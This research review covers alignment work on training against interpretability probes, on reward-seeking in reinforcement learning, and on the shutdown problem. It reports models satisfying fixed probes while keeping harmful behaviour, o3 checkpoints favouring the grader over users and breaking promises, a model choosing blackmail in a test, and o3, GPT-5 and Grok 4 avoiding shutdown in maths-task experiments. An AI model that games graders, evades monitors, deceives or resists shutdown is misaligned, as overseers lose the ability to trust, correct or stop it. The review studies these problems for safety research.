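In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers in Zurich and Tübingen tested the objection directly. They took two models that complied with harmful requests and trained them to be less harmful, and they trained a third to be more honest. Probes supplied the only signal about which behaviour was wanted.

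When the probes stayed fixed, the models learned to satisfy them while largely keeping the unwanted behaviour, as Mowshowitz would predict. When the researchers kept updating the probes during training, the behaviour improved. The versions they selected kept at least 95 per cent of the original models' scores on general tests. Probes trained afterwards detected harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as probes on the original models did.

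Nanda had expected updating the probes regularly to be more dangerous, because it might push a model towards internal activity that no simple probe could read. That didn't happen in these experiments. The fixed probes failed here although Goodfire's had worked, probably because this training acted directly on the activity the probes were reading, while Goodfire's probes read a separate copy.

The less harmful models often treated dangerous requests as harmless ones and seldom refused them. One responded to a question about making a bomb with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. This is safer than answering the original question, but a developer might have preferred a model that understood the request and declined it.

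The study is good evidence against a blanket ban. It is weaker evidence that the method would be safe for a leading model, because the models it tested had 7 to 14 billion parameters and the final check on their internal activity was another probe.

### Separate tools for training and testing

McGrath suggests using one set of interpretability methods for training and another for testing. Training methods have to run on every example, so they must use little compute. A test before release happens once, so developers can use something much more thorough, such as an AI agent that spends a long time investigating the model's internal activity. But McGrath concedes that many interpretability methods share assumptions about how models represent information, so they may miss the same problems. He says all the proposed solutions are still hypothetical.

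*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) is a small example of this split. The paper aimed to get models to say when a hint in the question had influenced their answer. It used a probe for this influence in training, and kept a separate behavioural measure to check that the improvement wasn't specific to the probe. The two measures were not entirely independent, however, because the probe had been trained using differences between the model's outputs with and without the hint.

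For a check to be independent in the sense that matters, it must work just as well on the faults that the training method misses:

P(check misses | guide misses) = P(check misses)

Suppose the guide and the check each miss 20 per cent of dishonest models. Training on the guide tends to leave the dishonest models that the guide misses. If the two methods' errors are independent, the check will still catch 80 per cent of these. But if the two methods tend to miss the same models, the check might catch only 10 per cent. It could still miss just 20 per cent of dishonest models overall, so a developer who measured each method separately wouldn't notice the difference.

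To find out, researchers would have to measure the guide and the check together. They could build models with a known fault, train them until the guide no longer detected it, and pick out the ones that still had it. Then they could see whether the check found the fault as often as it had before training. They would need to repeat this with different faults and stronger training, because a check that still works after mild training may fail after stronger training.

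Such a test also needs another way to tell which models still have the fault. This is fairly easy for false claims, because people can look up the facts. But Prasad and colleagues used Gemini both to label the data for their probes and to grade the final results, so any consistent mistake by Gemini could have affected both. They partly addressed this by checking labels by hand. For dishonesty, researchers can plant the fault themselves, as Goodfire did with the goblins, but they can't be sure that a planted fault resembles one that arises naturally.

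### How much interpretability has changed so far

This debate matters less if interpretability is a poor check. Nanda says he doesn't yet have a lie detector he trusts, and he regards the use of interpretability in Anthropic's published safety assessments as experimental. On this view, developers who refuse to train on internal activity are protecting a test that may not work, though they may still be right to do so if they expect it to improve.

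In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability research has had little practical effect for its size. They call a finding actionable if it leads someone to make a decision outside the field that they wouldn't otherwise have made. They would judge such work by how precisely it specifies the action and how well the action has been tested.

Many interpretability papers do little to help steer training or check the result. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of submissions had at least one reviewer who complained that the work wasn't actionable enough. An earlier study of citations found that other researchers mostly cite interpretability papers for their ideas, and seldom credit them with a change to training, architecture or evaluation. In one benchmark, ordinary prompting and fine-tuning often controlled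 models better than interpretability methods did.

Orgad and colleagues blame some of this on journals and conferences that reward new methods more than useful ones. Researchers also tend to study small models and simple tasks, and outsiders can't examine the internals of most leading models. There are successes, though. Robotics researchers estimated how each training demonstration affected a robot's performance, removed the harmful ones, and got state-of-the-art results with a third of the data. Anthropic has examined Claude's internal activity during a safety audit.

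*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* describes alignment as still relying on fine-tuning and data curation. In a later survey, Barez and colleagues are unsure whether current methods are good enough for the dangerous failures that behavioural tests handle badly, and they warn that a partial explanation can create false confidence. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda responds to such doubts by favouring problems that researchers can test on today's models. One of his examples is altering a model's internal activity so that it doesn't recognise that it is being tested, which could make ordinary behavioural tests more informative.

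### What builders can use

McGrath eventually wants to specify complicated behaviour and have training reliably produce it, which would require something like an invertible law. The closest Goodfire has come is predicting what behaviour a dataset will teach, which lets a developer reject or edit the dataset before paying for a training run. This method still needs someone to supply a dataset, but Goodfire hopes one day to work back to the data from a written description of the model.

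The probe rewards are a tested rule for reducing false claims in one model with 12 billion weights. The finding that models often represent information that they leave out of their answers was an unusually useful hint, because the probes behind it could also be used in the new training method. "Don't fight backprop" combines an exclusion, that deleting the unwanted part of each update won't work, with a hint that changing what training rewards might.

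Mowshowitz's rule is also an exclusion, and the experiments suggest that it is too broad. But it points to a difficulty that doesn't arise in Miller's engineering examples. An engineer can use mechanics both to choose a beam and to check it, because the beam doesn't change in response to the theory. Training changes a model in response to whatever measure guides it, so a developer who uses a good check to guide training may have to find another check.

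## Reward-seeking in reinforcement learning: an explanation before a remedy

In reinforcement learning, a program or model called the grader scores each attempt, and those scores guide training. A model can score well by doing what users and developers want, or by working out what the grader rewards and producing that. Researchers call the second habit reward-seeking. In one example, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for an odd number, but data attached to the request showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should ignore the user and satisfy the grader.

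The example is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that always skips difficult software tests is cheating, but it may do so out of habit, without representing a grader. Reward-seeking can also depend on the setting, so a model might reason about graders when it writes code but not when it chats.

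As long as the grader rewards what developers want, a reward-seeker behaves just like a model that shares their aims. Developers usually correct a wrong goal by adding training examples on which pursuing it earns a low score. That can't work on a reward-seeker, because its goal is a high score, and if it predicts the grader correctly it will do well on every example they add.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

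To tell the two kinds of model apart, researchers have to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Putting the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because models can recognise the test. In one case where the grader and the user preferred different code, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a trap and wrote what the user preferred.

Højmark and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what the grader rewards. The documents never showed an AI acting on this information, so the models couldn't simply copy the behaviour. Most concerned points of programming style where neither choice is better, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks.

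In early experiments the documents described only one authority's preference, and the results were ambiguous. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that EU law favoured a certain style. It inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law and adopted the style. Similarly, a model whose goal is to help users might copy the grader's preference because it assumes that users share it.

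The final version therefore sets two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants single quotes and users want double quotes, and another copy learns the reverse. If R₁ is the rate of single quotes in the first copy and R₂ the rate in the second, the measure of reward-seeking is

Δ = ln[R₁/(1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂/(1 − R₂)]

A positive Δ means the model follows the grader's preference. The formula uses log-odds because a difference in rates can't grow much when a model already uses one style nearly all the time.

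The researchers checked the method on three versions of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right authority in nearly every comparison. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The original model had favoured the grader, and the training may have been too weak to reverse this.

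### How o3's choices changed during training

OpenAI saved copies of o3, called checkpoints, at different stages of a reinforcement learning run meant only to improve its abilities. The run included no safety training, so the checkpoints are not the o3 that the public used. Højmark and colleagues made 36 fine-tuned versions of each of four checkpoints and tested their programming style on 14 sets of tasks.

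On average, later checkpoints favored the grader more strongly in conflicts with users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which counts against the idea that they had simply become better at absorbing documents. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on longer programming exercises.

The researchers then tested honesty instead of programming style. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but its task then turned out to require the tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

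| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In the late checkpoint, the odds of a broken promise were about 68 times as high when the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task as when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. In the early checkpoint, they were about twice as high. Before it read any of the documents, the late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise, even though the same documents described the leadership as preferring a finished task. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern.

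In the early figures, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its original level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general. The difference between the two copies' rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

Training a model to cheat had an effect similar to that of the later stages of o3's run. The researchers compared the original gpt-oss-120b with a version that had learned to cheat on tests. Changing the model's beliefs about the grader shifted its programming style by an average of 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

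Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The effect did not appear. The o3 result still stands, since the two models were trained differently, but it is an open question which feature of o3's training caused the effect.

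### Why a trait spreads

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety group Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a general mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, training on more varied environments (types of task, each with its own grader) favours strategies that work in many of them, including reward-seeking.

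An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gives a similar prediction and a possible mechanism for it. For each environment, it tracks p, the share of attempts in which the AI reasons about reward; s(R), the average score of those attempts; and s(L), the average score of all the others. Two further quantities describe how quickly each kind of attempt improves with practice and how far practice in one environment carries over to the rest.

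The core of the toy model resembles an equation that biologists use for natural selection:

dp/dt = p(1 − p)[s(R) − s(L)]

Training makes reasoning about reward more common when attempts that include it score higher than attempts that don't. Training can't strengthen this reasoning if the model never does it. In a single environment, reward-seeking can become dominant because it scores better from the start, or because it starts out worse but improves faster.

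There is some evidence that thinking about the grader raises scores. Højmark and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader during training tasks. The model's behaviour changed and its reward fell.

### Two environments, then ten

A small example with invented numbers shows why variety could matter. Suppose a developer can afford 1,000 training attempts, and a model can learn either a separate trick for each environment or one general method of working out what the grader wants. After k attempts at practising an approach, its success rate is

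s = k/(k + h)

where h is the number of attempts it takes to reach 50 per cent. Let h be 100 for each local trick and 400 for the general method, which is harder to learn. Practising a local trick helps in only one environment, while practising the general method helps in all of them.

| Number of environments | Attempts in each | Success with local tricks | Success with the general method |
|---|---|---|---|
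| 2 | 500 | 83% | 71% |
| 10 | 100 | 50% | 71% |

With two environments, each trick gets enough practice to beat the general method. With ten, each trick gets a fifth as much practice, but the general method still benefits from all 1,000 attempts.

Suppose a model has both sets of skills at these levels and starts out using the general method 10 per cent of the time. If the skills stay fixed, the selection equation multiplies the odds of using the general method by e^([s(R) − s(L)]t) after training time t. After 12 units of training time, the model's use of the general method falls to about 3 per cent with two environments and rises to about 59 per cent with ten.

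The two approaches are equally successful when the number of environments is

n = h(general)/h(local) = 400/100 = 4

This tie holds for a training budget of any size. That follows from the simple learning curve and may not be true of real training.

The calculation would apply equally to any other skill that transfers, such as arithmetic or reading instructions carefully. Reward-seeking is a special concern because every environment has a grader, so the habit can be useful in all of them.

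The toy model also assumes that the two kinds of skill develop separately, which *Physics of RL* concedes is probably unrealistic. For example, knowing that the grader runs certain tests is little help to a model that can't program. One reader objected that if reward-seeking depends on local skills in this way, training may just improve the local skills. *Physics of RL* suggests a version of the toy model in which learning local skills also raises the score of reward-seeking attempts, and reward-seeking becomes more likely in that version.

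So far, researchers have measured an increase in reward-seeking during one run of o3, and van der Weij's group has checked its framework against several reinforcement learning pipelines. The o3 experiment doesn't test the prediction about variety, because all four checkpoints came from the same run and the later ones had just trained for longer. A direct test would train copies of one model on two, ten and perhaps a hundred environments with the same total computation, then measure Δ for each. *Physics of RL* proposes starting with small models in which researchers can set the advantage of reward-seeking.

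### Variety in safety training

The prediction seems to clash with evidence that varied training improves conduct. Anthropic found that adding unused tools to safety conversations made misconduct fall somewhat faster, and OpenAI found that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations improved behaviour on dozens of unrelated tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced OpenAI's main results on the open-weight gpt-oss-20b, but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

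These experiments varied the situation while rewarding the same good conduct throughout. On the selection account, this should favour good conduct over narrow habits, because good conduct earns a reward in every situation. Van der Weij's prediction instead concerns varied tasks, each of which might have its own local trick. The results and the prediction are therefore compatible, and may have the same explanation.

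But a model that seeks reward can score as well as one that is committed to good conduct when graders consistently reward good conduct. It would also pass later safety tests if it expected their graders to want the same thing. Researchers could find out what the varied safety training had taught by giving the finished models conflicting documents about graders and developers, as Højmark's team did with o3. If the models stopped behaving well when they believed that graders no longer wanted it, the training would have taught them to behave well only as a way to get reward.

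### Studying behaviour as it develops

The o3 experiment followed a habit as it developed during training, which is the kind of research that Biderman and colleagues want more of. One advantage is earlier warning. They cite evidence that checkpoints from partway through a run are better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what the final model will memorise. A developer who sees a model starting to memorise private data could change the data before the run ends.

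Apollo Research changed its priorities for a similar reason. Tests of current models can't show what the next generation will do, so *Apollo Update May 2026* ranks them below research on how trends in training shape behaviour. Related work has begun on simpler systems. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 different task sequences and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that the most noticeable features of the environments drove how the agents' goals carried over.

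Reinforcement learning is only one possible source of trouble. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied habits that Google's Gemini models pick up from fine-tuning on written answers. Two of these, confusion about the date and choosing blackmail in an artificial test, came largely from the "teacher" model that wrote the answers. For certain small sets of prompts, deleting the examples didn't remove either habit, but having a different teacher answer those prompts did. They don't know which features of the data carry the habits, so they have an effective change without a full explanation.

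### Explanation and remedy

Researchers can explain reward-seeking better than they can remedy it. Højmark's results show developers that good behaviour under one grader doesn't guarantee good behaviour when the model expects a different one. The argument that adding more training examples won't remove reward-seeking would rule out one remedy, but it rests on reasoning about how graders work, not yet on an experiment, and it assumes that the model predicts the grader correctly.

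The selection equation also suggests a possible remedy, which is to reduce the advantage that reward-seeking has over honest effort. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that inoculation prompting could help, because a well-intentioned model can score nearly as well as a reward-seeker if the training prompt asks for the shortcut. *Fitness-Seekers* also treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that training might favour, so a remedy aimed only at thoughts about reward could leave the others in place.

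With reliable measurements, the framework could become an invertible law. In the invented example, a developer could calculate that training favors local tricks over reward-seeking when there are fewer than four environments. But a model that had learned only three local tricks would be of little use, since developers vary the training to produce skills that work elsewhere. They would need a way to keep that variety while making reward-seeking less advantageous, and the equation doesn't provide one.

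## The shutdown problem: from an impossibility theorem to a proposed agent

The researchers who measured reward-seeking in o3 could examine a model that already existed. An AI agent able to stop people from shutting it down would be much more dangerous to experiment on, so some researchers have tried to work out mathematically how such an agent would behave.

The shutdown problem is the task of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent that did nothing would meet the first two requirements, so the difficulty lies in meeting all three. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay on because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent that had the goal of shutting down would also be a problem, since it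 might misbehave to make people press the button.

### An early attempt

Nate Soares and colleagues set out the problem in their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*. Thorstad (2026) lists their four requirements in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The agent should tolerate or help with attempts to alter it or turn it off, avoid deceiving or manipulating its programmers, tend to repair safety measures that break, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

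One idea they examined was utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong had proposed. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected number. Suppose an agent expects 10 units of utility if it keeps running and 2 if it shuts down. The designer adds a correction of 8 to the value of shutdown, which makes the two equal, and adjusts the correction whenever the other numbers change. The agent then gains nothing by pressing the shutdown button or by preventing someone else from pressing it.

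But it also has nothing to gain by keeping the button working, so it wouldn't spend even a minute fixing a loose wire. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) summarises the finding by Soares's team that such an agent would act as if shutdown were impossible and would have no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down safely.

### Three theorems

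Soares's team had also proved that agents that maximise expected utility often have an incentive to interfere with the button. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems about a wider class of agents. The theorems rest on nine conditions.

| Condition | In words | Theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available | 1, 2, 3 |
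| Transitivity | If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z | 1, 2, 3 |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what it would do at the next step and takes this into account now | 1 |
| Better Chances | If the agent prefers X to Y, it prefers a higher chance of X, and the reverse | 1 |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | If the agent is indifferent between two outcomes, it doesn't mind moving probability from one to the other | 1 |
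| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent cares about the results of tampering with the button, but not about the tampering itself | 1 |
| Completeness | Given any two options, the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally | 2, 3 |
| Pareto Indifference | The agent is indifferent between two futures with the same achievements at each step and the same time of shutdown | 3 |
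| Minimal Patience | In at least one case, the agent gives up something now to get more later | 3 |

The first theorem connects what an agent prefers to what it does. The agent can leave the button alone, in which case someone presses it with probability g. It can also try to prevent the pressing, which lowers the probability to f, or try to cause it, which raises the probability to h. Let U be the future the agent expects if nobody presses the button and P the future it expects if somebody does. By Backward Induction, the three actions amount to these gambles:

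Prevent = fP + (1 − f)U

Leave = gP + (1 − g)U

Cause = hP + (1 − h)U

If f, g and h are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the agent gets U with probability 0.9 by preventing the button press, 0.5 by leaving the button alone and 0.1 by causing the press. By Better Chances, an agent that prefers U to P will therefore choose to prevent the press, and one that prefers P to U will choose to cause it. The two indifference conditions and Transitivity ensure that the agent's attitude to tampering doesn't change this ranking.

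An agent might avoid this problem by having no preference between U and P, but the second theorem shows that this is rarely possible if its preferences are complete. Suppose the agent has no preference between X and Y. By Completeness, it values them exactly equally. If it prefers X+, a slightly better version of X, to X itself, then by Transitivity it also prefers X+ to Y. A slight improvement to Y would likewise make the agent prefer it to X.

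Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. Its run can be short or long, and in either case it discovers between zero and five facts. Between runs of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. There are 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run. For each short run, there is at most one long run where the agent can lack a preference between the two, so it can lack a preference in at most six pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to tamper with the shutdown button.

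The third theorem concerns agents willing to spend the time and resources that tampering usually takes. An agent might prefer ⟨4, 4⟩, a run in which it discovers four facts at each of two steps, to ⟨4, shutdown⟩, a run in which it discovers four facts and is then shut down. If it is also patient enough to prefer ⟨3, 6⟩ to ⟨4, 4⟩, then by Transitivity it prefers ⟨3, 6⟩ to ⟨4, shutdown⟩, so it will give up a fact now to avoid shutdown later. An agent with the opposite attitude to shutdown will make a similar sacrifice to cause it. More patient agents will sacrifice more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

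### A prohibition with a list of exits

These results have Popper's technological form: you can't build an agent that meets the conditions, prefers to stay on and leaves its off button alone. Unlike the conservation of energy, they are mathematical, so no experiment could refute them. An experiment could only show whether a particular agent meets the conditions.

An agent that reliably leaves the button alone must therefore violate at least one condition. Thornley asks of each condition whether builders could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether that would help. An agent without Backward Induction wouldn't think even one step ahead. An agent without Better Chances could hardly act sensibly under uncertainty, and one without Minimal Patience would be close to useless. Violating Transitivity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong's correction violates Option Set Independence and has the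 drawbacks that Soares's team found. Builders could try to train an aversion to tampering, but "tampering" is a complicated idea, and Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident the aversion was general and strong enough.

That left Completeness, though Thornley at first described it only as a possibility he was exploring. A companion post, also called *The Shutdown Problem*, treats the task as a search for preferences that would keep an agent useful and willing to shut down.

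Violating one of the theorem's conditions is necessary to solve the shutdown problem, but not sufficient. An agent with no preferences at all violates Completeness, but it is useless. Someone still had to think of a particular kind of incompleteness that would help.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

People often have incomplete preferences. You might prefer mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, yet have no preference between pistachio and either one. If you valued pistachio and plain mint exactly equally, you would prefer mint with chips to pistachio.

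*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proposes an agent with preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. The agent can pursue goals because it prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, however good one of them is. The idea resembles a view in population ethics on which only populations of the same size can be compared.

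"Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference between them if it would choose at random.

Thornley illustrates the proposal with a badly misaligned agent that cares only about making paperclips. People want to shut it down, and it can allow this or resist. If it resists, it gives up one paperclip at the first step but is much more likely to run for longer.

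| Choice | Paperclips in a short life | Paperclips in a long life | Chance of a long life | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, because resisting yields 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 expected paperclips, while allowing shutdown yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. A POST agent has no preference between a short life and a long one, so the higher chance of a long life gives it no reason to resist. It compares lives of the same length, and whether the life is short or long, allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip, so it allows shutdown even though its goal is still paperclips.

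Thornley needs further assumptions to get from POST to this behaviour. The main one is that an agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them. If a shop chooses your ice cream by spinning a wheel and you have no preference among the flavours, you won't bribe the staff to bias the wheel. From this and POST (extended from trajectories to gambles over them), Thornley proves that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between different lengths of life, a property he calls Neutrality. The agent then never resists shutdown, provided that every way of resisting means giving something up and that it never chooses an option when it prefers another available one.

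When resisting shutdown requires no sacrifice, the proof no longer applies and the agent may choose at random whether to resist. Neutrality also keeps the agent from giving anything up to make shutdown more likely, so it has no reason to mend a broken off switch unless repairs are part of its job. POST therefore doesn't meet all the requirements from 2015, and Thornley doesn't claim it does. He offers it as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to give an agent the right goals and also fail to make it dependably averse to resisting shutdown.

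### Training an agent to choose at random

Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to produce an agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation. To get one that chooses its length of life at random, Thornley, Roman and colleagues have it play the same small game many times, without remembering earlier rounds, and pay it less for a length it has already chosen often. In round i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

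r = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a life of that length. The researchers call this DReST, for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories".

If λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths, an agent that chose a long life in the first two rounds has its third-round reward multiplied by 0.9^(2 − 1) = 0.9 if it chooses long again, and by 0.9^(0 − 1), or about 1.11, if it chooses short. The agent would do best to alternate, but it can't remember what it did last time, so its best policy is to choose each length half the time and then collect as many coins as it can. The researchers proved that any policy that maximises this reward has both properties.

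They first tried it on very simple agents in a small grid of squares containing three coins. A round lasted four moves unless the agent stepped on a button that added four more. They measured how evenly it chose between the two lengths with the formula

neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l)

which gives 1 for an even split between two lengths l and 0 for an agent that always chooses the same one. Their measure of usefulness was the share of the available coins that the agent collected, given the length it had chosen. Agents with an ordinary reward nearly always pressed the button, and scored 0.199 for neutrality and 0.936 for usefulness. DReST agents scored 0.9945 and 0.900. They also learned to collect coins about as quickly.

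These agents were tested on the same grid they were trained on, so they might have memorised it. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 grids with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 grids with new designs. A later version, on the forum LessWrong under the same title, adds two language models with 8 billion weights each. These were trained on 2,048 written scenarios, each with four options, a good and a bad one for each of two lengths.

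| System | Neutrality without DReST | Neutrality with DReST | Usefulness without DReST | Usefulness with DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid agent (PPO) | 0.000 | 0.747 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Grid agent (A2C) | 0.000 | 0.769 | 0.635 | 0.742 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.009 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.709 | 0.999 | 0.944 | 1.000 |

The gain in the grid agents' usefulness surprised the researchers. Agents with the ordinary reward had done better on the training grids, so they had probably overfitted. Choosing at random may have kept the DReST agents from doing the same.

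The most informative test gave the language models a choice like the paperclip agent's. In 500 new scenarios, they could make a later shutdown more likely, which raised their expected score but lowered their score for any given shutdown time. Their training had not involved uncertain outcomes, so this tested Thornley's prediction that POST leads to Neutrality. The average probability of influencing shutdown fell from 62 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 42 to 23 per cent for Llama.

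This supports the prediction, but the theory requires the probability of influencing shutdown to be zero. After training, influencing shutdown was the most likely option in almost none of the scenarios, down from more than half before, so a model that always took its most likely option would hardly ever do it. A model that samples its answers, as chatbots usually do, would still do it quite often. Llama also learned something cruder than Neutrality, because it became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score for every length. In all these scenarios, the models picked from a list of options and faced no real shutdown.

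### Objections to the proposal

Thornley argues that a POST agent would not resist shutdown half the time, even though it chooses at random between lives of different lengths. His reason is that, outside a toy grid, a competent agent regards every length of life as possible. Whether it allows shutdown or resists, it might survive for a minute or a year, and only the probabilities differ. It is therefore choosing between gambles over the same lengths, and Neutrality applies to that choice.

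Another worry is that somebody could exploit an agent with incomplete preferences through a series of trades that leaves it worse off, and that the agent would complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley answers that the agent can make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but a builder only needs it to be possible.

Thorstad raises a more practical problem, comparing the POST agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes. The tax-dodger reasons that keeping the money is better whether or not they go to jail, so they shouldn't pay. This reasoning fails because refusing makes jail more likely. Thornley had anticipated this sort of objection. The tax-dodger prefers paying and staying free to keeping the money and going to jail, whereas the POST agent has no preference between a short life and a long one, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards.

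The agent's users may still lose out. If a grid has one coin in a short round and 100 in a long one, an ordinary agent collects 100, while a neutral one averages 50.5 and still gets a perfect usefulness score. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. An agent that regards every length of life as possible wouldn't give up half its work this way, but it also wouldn't pay for a backup battery just to keep itself running. Thornley argues that such agents can still do valuable work. The team plans to test this but hasn't yet.

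An agent could also create other agents that don't share its neutrality. *Towards shutdownable agents* concedes that POST by itself gives no guarantee against this. Exact copies would be neutral too, and an agent that won't sacrifice anything to avoid shutdown won't sacrifice anything to hide what it is doing. People should therefore find attempts to create non-neutral agents easier to notice, but only if hiding them would require some sacrifice.

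Thorstad's deepest disagreement is about whether the theorems describe the situation that matters. His dog prefers to eat disgusting things it finds on walks, but drops them when he tells it to. Similarly, a shutdown request gives an agent new information, perhaps that carrying on would be disastrous, and an agent that cares about human wishes may then prefer to shut down. Thornley, Roman and colleagues object that such solutions need an agent that already has the user's interests as its goal, so they seem to depend on solving the alignment problem first. Thorstad answers that an agent can fall well short of perfect alignment without ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

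Neither side disputes the proof. An agent that dislikes disobeying requests violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, and one that changes its mind about the value of staying on no longer prefers U to P. Thorstad is therefore relying on two possibilities that the first theorem leaves open. Whether training reliably produces either kind of agent is an empirical question. The approaches may also be compatible. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a person, and also argues for incomplete preferences.

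### Whether theory has to come first

Soares (2016), in *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, defends this kind of work by imagining a civilisation that learns to fly before it discovers calculus. With enough trial and error its engineers might reach space, but they couldn't steer to a chosen place on the Moon. To learn how, it would help to ask at what speed and angle a cannonball would go into orbit around a perfectly round Earth with no air. The question might seem irrelevant to a rocket engineer, since nobody plans to fire rockets out of cannons. Thornley's agent, with its tidy preferences and single button, is a similarly simplified case.

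The argument is strongest when a failed test could have irreversible consequences. Builders can learn from a chatbot that gives bad advice, but perhaps not from a powerful agent that prevents its own shutdown. However, theorists can't check their assumptions on such an agent either, and a proof from false assumptions is no more reliable than an experiment on a weaker system.

Some theorems about shutdown rest on doubtful assumptions. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar showed that if training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the training data, agents will probably avoid shutdown in certain unfamiliar situations. Thorstad questions this assumption, replying that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never encountered one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to theorems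 by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that we can learn little about how a particular agent will behave from facts about most of the goals an agent could have.

Thornley's theorems avoid this objection because they contain no claim about which preferences are likely. For the same reason, a developer can't use them to determine whether a given language model's preferences are stable enough for the theorems to apply.

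Experiments suggest that current models may resist being shut down. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. The resistance looks more like confusion about which instruction took priority than a settled preference for staying on. These experiments are weak evidence about future agents, since nothing of value was at stake, but no theorem about ideal agents would have revealed what they found.

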